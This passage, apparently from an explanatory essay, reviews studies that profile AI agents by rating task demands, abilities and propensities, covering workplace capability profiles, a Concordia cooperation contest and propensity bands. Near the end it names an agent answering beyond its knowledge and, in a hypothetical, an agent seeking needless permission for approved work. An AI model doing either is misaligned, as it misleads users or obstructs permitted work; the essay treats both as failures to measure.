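A good profile should predict results on tasks that weren't used to build it. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success from the question's text.

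The table shows each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing would score .50. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | .84 | .81 | .84 |
| Questions from new tasks | .81 | .74 | .79 |
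| Questions from new benchmarks | .75 | .48 | .69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, which matter more when deciding where to use an agent. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other methods.

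Predictions were worse on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and the drop was larger for some models than for others. The AUROC fell from .88 to .83 for GPT-4o and from .85 to .71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the range of questions, including too few very hard ones.

These results support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles. The random forest learned from the ratings and each model's answers, without using the 18 ability levels. It could have predicted just as well even if some rubrics measured something other than what their names suggest. A more direct test of the profiles would predict success from the gaps between ability and demand, as in the invented example. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that does this but recommend the random forest for prediction.

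The comparison also doesn't show that 18 scales are necessary. Six of the ratings predicted about as well as the full set, and two pairs of ratings correlated above .80. None of the methods in the table used a single rating of overall difficulty, the most obvious alternative, although GPT-4o could easily supply one. Such a rating is worth testing because separate factors predicted scores only slightly better than a plain average in Zhu's leaderboard analysis.

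A single difficulty rating should predict performance least well when models have different strengths. Suppose a large model knows a lot but reasons poorly, and a small one reasons well but knows little. A history question and a logic puzzle could have the same difficulty rating, but the large model would probably fail the puzzle and the small one the history question. A fair comparison between a single rating and several scales would therefore report results for such pairs of models separately, since an average over all questions could hide the benefit of using several.

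### Independent of other systems but not of the tasks

Zhou and colleagues say that the ability levels they estimate do not depend on any population of systems. This is an advantage over percentiles and z-scores, which change with the reference group. Llama's level of 4.3 comes only from its own answers, so it would stay the same if ten stronger models were added to the study.

However, the levels depend on which questions are in the test. The filter removes questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured, but keeps questions that demand the same level of both. In an invented example, half the questions at knowledge level 4 need almost no reasoning, and the other half need reasoning at level 4. An agent answers 80% of the first half correctly and 20% of the second. Its success rate is 50%, so it gets a knowledge level of about 4. If the test included only the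 first half, its success rate would be 80% and its knowledge level would be higher, even though it knows no more.

Levels above 5 also depend on an assumption about the curve. Some models answer more than half of the hardest questions correctly, so the level at which they would fail half the time lies beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight when fitting each curve. Harder questions would be a better basis for comparing the strongest models.

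### Whether the ratings are right

The method needs ratings of thousands of questions, so a language model has to do most of the rating. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of questions and then agree on a level for each. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and this consensus ranged from .75 to .94 across scales, which suggests that the model applied the rubrics much as the people did.

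Prunty and colleagues found weaker agreement with a different set of 18 rubrics. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rate more than 19,000 questions. The two models' ratings were almost uncorrelated on two scales, attention and remembering planned actions, so the researchers dropped those scales. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from .38 to .81, and half were below .50. The two models' ratings were usually within one level of each other, but this is likely even by chance when nearly every question gets one of two adjacent levels. For example, 97% of the final ratings for language were at level 1 or 2.

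Even raters who agree perfectly may be wrong about which abilities an AI system needs for a task. Prunty and colleagues note that human programmers rely on planning and practised skills, while language models often succeed by matching patterns in code. A rating based on how people do the task could therefore predict that a model will fail when it can succeed another way.

The rubrics can also leave out a demand. Suppose K fails a simple expenses task because it can't operate a drop-down menu. If the rubrics cover reasoning and knowledge but not software use, the failure will lower K's estimated reasoning or knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics do not cover navigation, images or robotics. A tester could look for omissions by finding groups of tasks on which an agent does much worse than predicted, then checking what those tasks have in common.

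A correlation between demands and failures can't rule out another cause, although Zhou and colleagues describe their method as giving causal explanations. Experiments that change one demand at a time could rule out other causes. If a tester replaces the menu with a text box and K then succeeds, the menu was probably the problem.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They built a test of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and rated how much each question demands each of the 16 remaining capabilities. Many of these demands tended to occur together, so they merged the capabilities into eight groups.

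Grouping abilities that the same questions tend to require makes the statistics easier but the profile harder to interpret. "Action planning and simulation", for example, combines planning, practised skills, imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning. Grouping them doesn't show that a system good at one will be good at the others.

The statistical model used the soft minimum with τ = 1 and estimated a range of plausible values for each capability. Prunty and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated agents whose true capabilities they knew. Across the eight groups, the estimates correlated with the true values at between .76 and .92. However, the same model had generated the simulated answers, so the test shows only that the method works if real agents behave as the model assumes. They did not check whether performance on real tasks follows the same rule and left that to later work.

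They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The profiles had very similar shapes, and scores varied much more across capabilities than across systems. Memory for facts, language and social understanding were generally strongest, while planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of unseen objects were weakest. The two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall levels, and their lead was largest on action planning and on combining information (which includes working memory and switching between tasks). On combining information, Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.06 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.90, while the other four systems scored between about 2 and 4. On action planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and Gemini 3 Flash, the next best, 2.37.

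The shared shape may come partly from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each capability and do not assume that level 4 on one equals level 4 on another. If the rubric for unseen objects gave low levels to tasks that are hard for language models, every system would appear weak on that capability. This problem can affect claims that a system remembers facts better than it tracks objects, but not comparisons of two systems on the same capability.

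The overall levels also depend on the other systems in the analysis. The model can't distinguish an agent that is better at everything from one that had an easier starting point. When Prunty and colleagues gave each simulated agent its own starting point, the estimated overall levels correlated only .12 with the true ones. With a shared starting point, the correlation was .98, but adding or removing a system can then shift every system's level. Their method is therefore less independent of which other systems are tested than Zhou and colleagues claim theirs is.

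To connect the profiles with work, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities. They then used these points as weights to average each system's capability scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from research to building rapport. The order was unlikely to change much between activities, because employees weighted the capabilities similarly for many of them and the systems had similar strengths.

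The weighted average in this last step can again hide a capability that is too low for the job. The employees also rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work demanded. Reading delivery notes, for instance, depends on language, but only simple language. Prunty and colleagues say their scores compare systems and do not give the probability of success. The scores could help a firm choose which system to try first, but the firm would still need a trial.

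### Profiles of agents in a cooperation contest

Multiple-choice questions test few of the demands that agents face when they deal with others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a contest in Concordia, a text-based simulation. In the contest's mixed-motive games, players could gain by cooperating but might also be tempted to act selfishly. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

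Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the software around the model, so differences between the agents' profiles must come from that software or from chance.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they expected it to require, such as persuasion or negotiation, so they could not choose labels to fit the results. On a scale from the worst possible score (0) to the best (1), the average agent scored 0.43. Five of the labels, including persuasion and coordination, were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

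Smith and colleagues then inferred each agent's abilities from its results. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a simple "rational" agent used for comparison, and the worst agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Three kinds of statistical model predicted scores from the labels, settings and players' roles better than a model that always predicted the same score.

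That is an easy standard to beat. The labels are also hard to separate from the settings. Four of the five settings required persuasion, so an agent that did well in those four but not in the fifth, haggling, might look persuasive even if it succeeded for another reason. Only the pub game had the labels for coordination, hidden information and social networks, so its results can't show which of the three caused an agent's difficulty. Having agents play the pub game with and without hidden information would help separate them.

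Testers could also publish a profile only if it predicts the agent's results in new games better than the agent's average does. If a profile fails this test, the agent may behave too erratically for a profile to be useful, or the labels may omit demands that affect its results.

### From abilities to propensities

An agent with more ability than a task needs will usually succeed, but too much of a propensity can make it fail, as can too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replaced the single demand level with a band that the agent's propensity should fall within. For example, suppose an agent that prefers red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red could lead it to choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot has $200, the agent can have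 a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

With a propensity θ and a band from *l* to *u*, the formula is

chance of success = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

The first σ falls when the agent has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. *a* sets how sharply the curve drops, and *A* makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −1 to +1, their usual settings give *a* ≈ 2.72 and *A* ≈ 1.14. An agent at 0 then succeeds every time, one at +1 succeeds about 57% of the time, and one at +2 only 7%.

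Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each propensity, so that failures would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability, and had GPT-4.1 rate the band for each question. They then prompted 12 language models to show each propensity at seven levels. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured and prompted levels correlated at .90 or higher.

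The method can therefore detect a change that a prompt produces. As with the personality questionnaires, this doesn't show that it accurately measures differences between models that haven't been given such prompts.

Adding propensity ratings slightly improved predictions of success. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, rating how strongly each question pushes a model to answer beyond its knowledge raised the average AUROC by about .02. On six existing benchmarks, adding three propensity ratings raised AUROC by .019 for benchmarks left out of training, with an improvement for 10 of 12 models. For benchmarks included in training, the gain was only .0015, which could easily be chance.

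The added information described the questions rather than the models' measured propensities, so the results don't directly test whether a caution score from one set of tasks predicts a model's behaviour on another. Testing this would require measuring each model once, then using that fixed score to predict its results on new tasks.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities, with rubrics that testers could use across many kinds of task. This could make profiles from different studies easier to compare, if the same propensity affects behaviour in all those tasks.

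The firm could apply this idea to K's caution. Paying £8,000 to a new supplier without permission should count as a failure, even if the supplier is genuine, and so should asking permission to reorder printer paper that a manager has already approved. The large payment sets a lower limit on how cautious K should be, and the printer paper sets an upper one. If K gets both kinds of task right, its caution is in the range the firm needs. K's original score of 70% couldn't have shown this, because every request for permission counted as caution, even when it was unnecessary.
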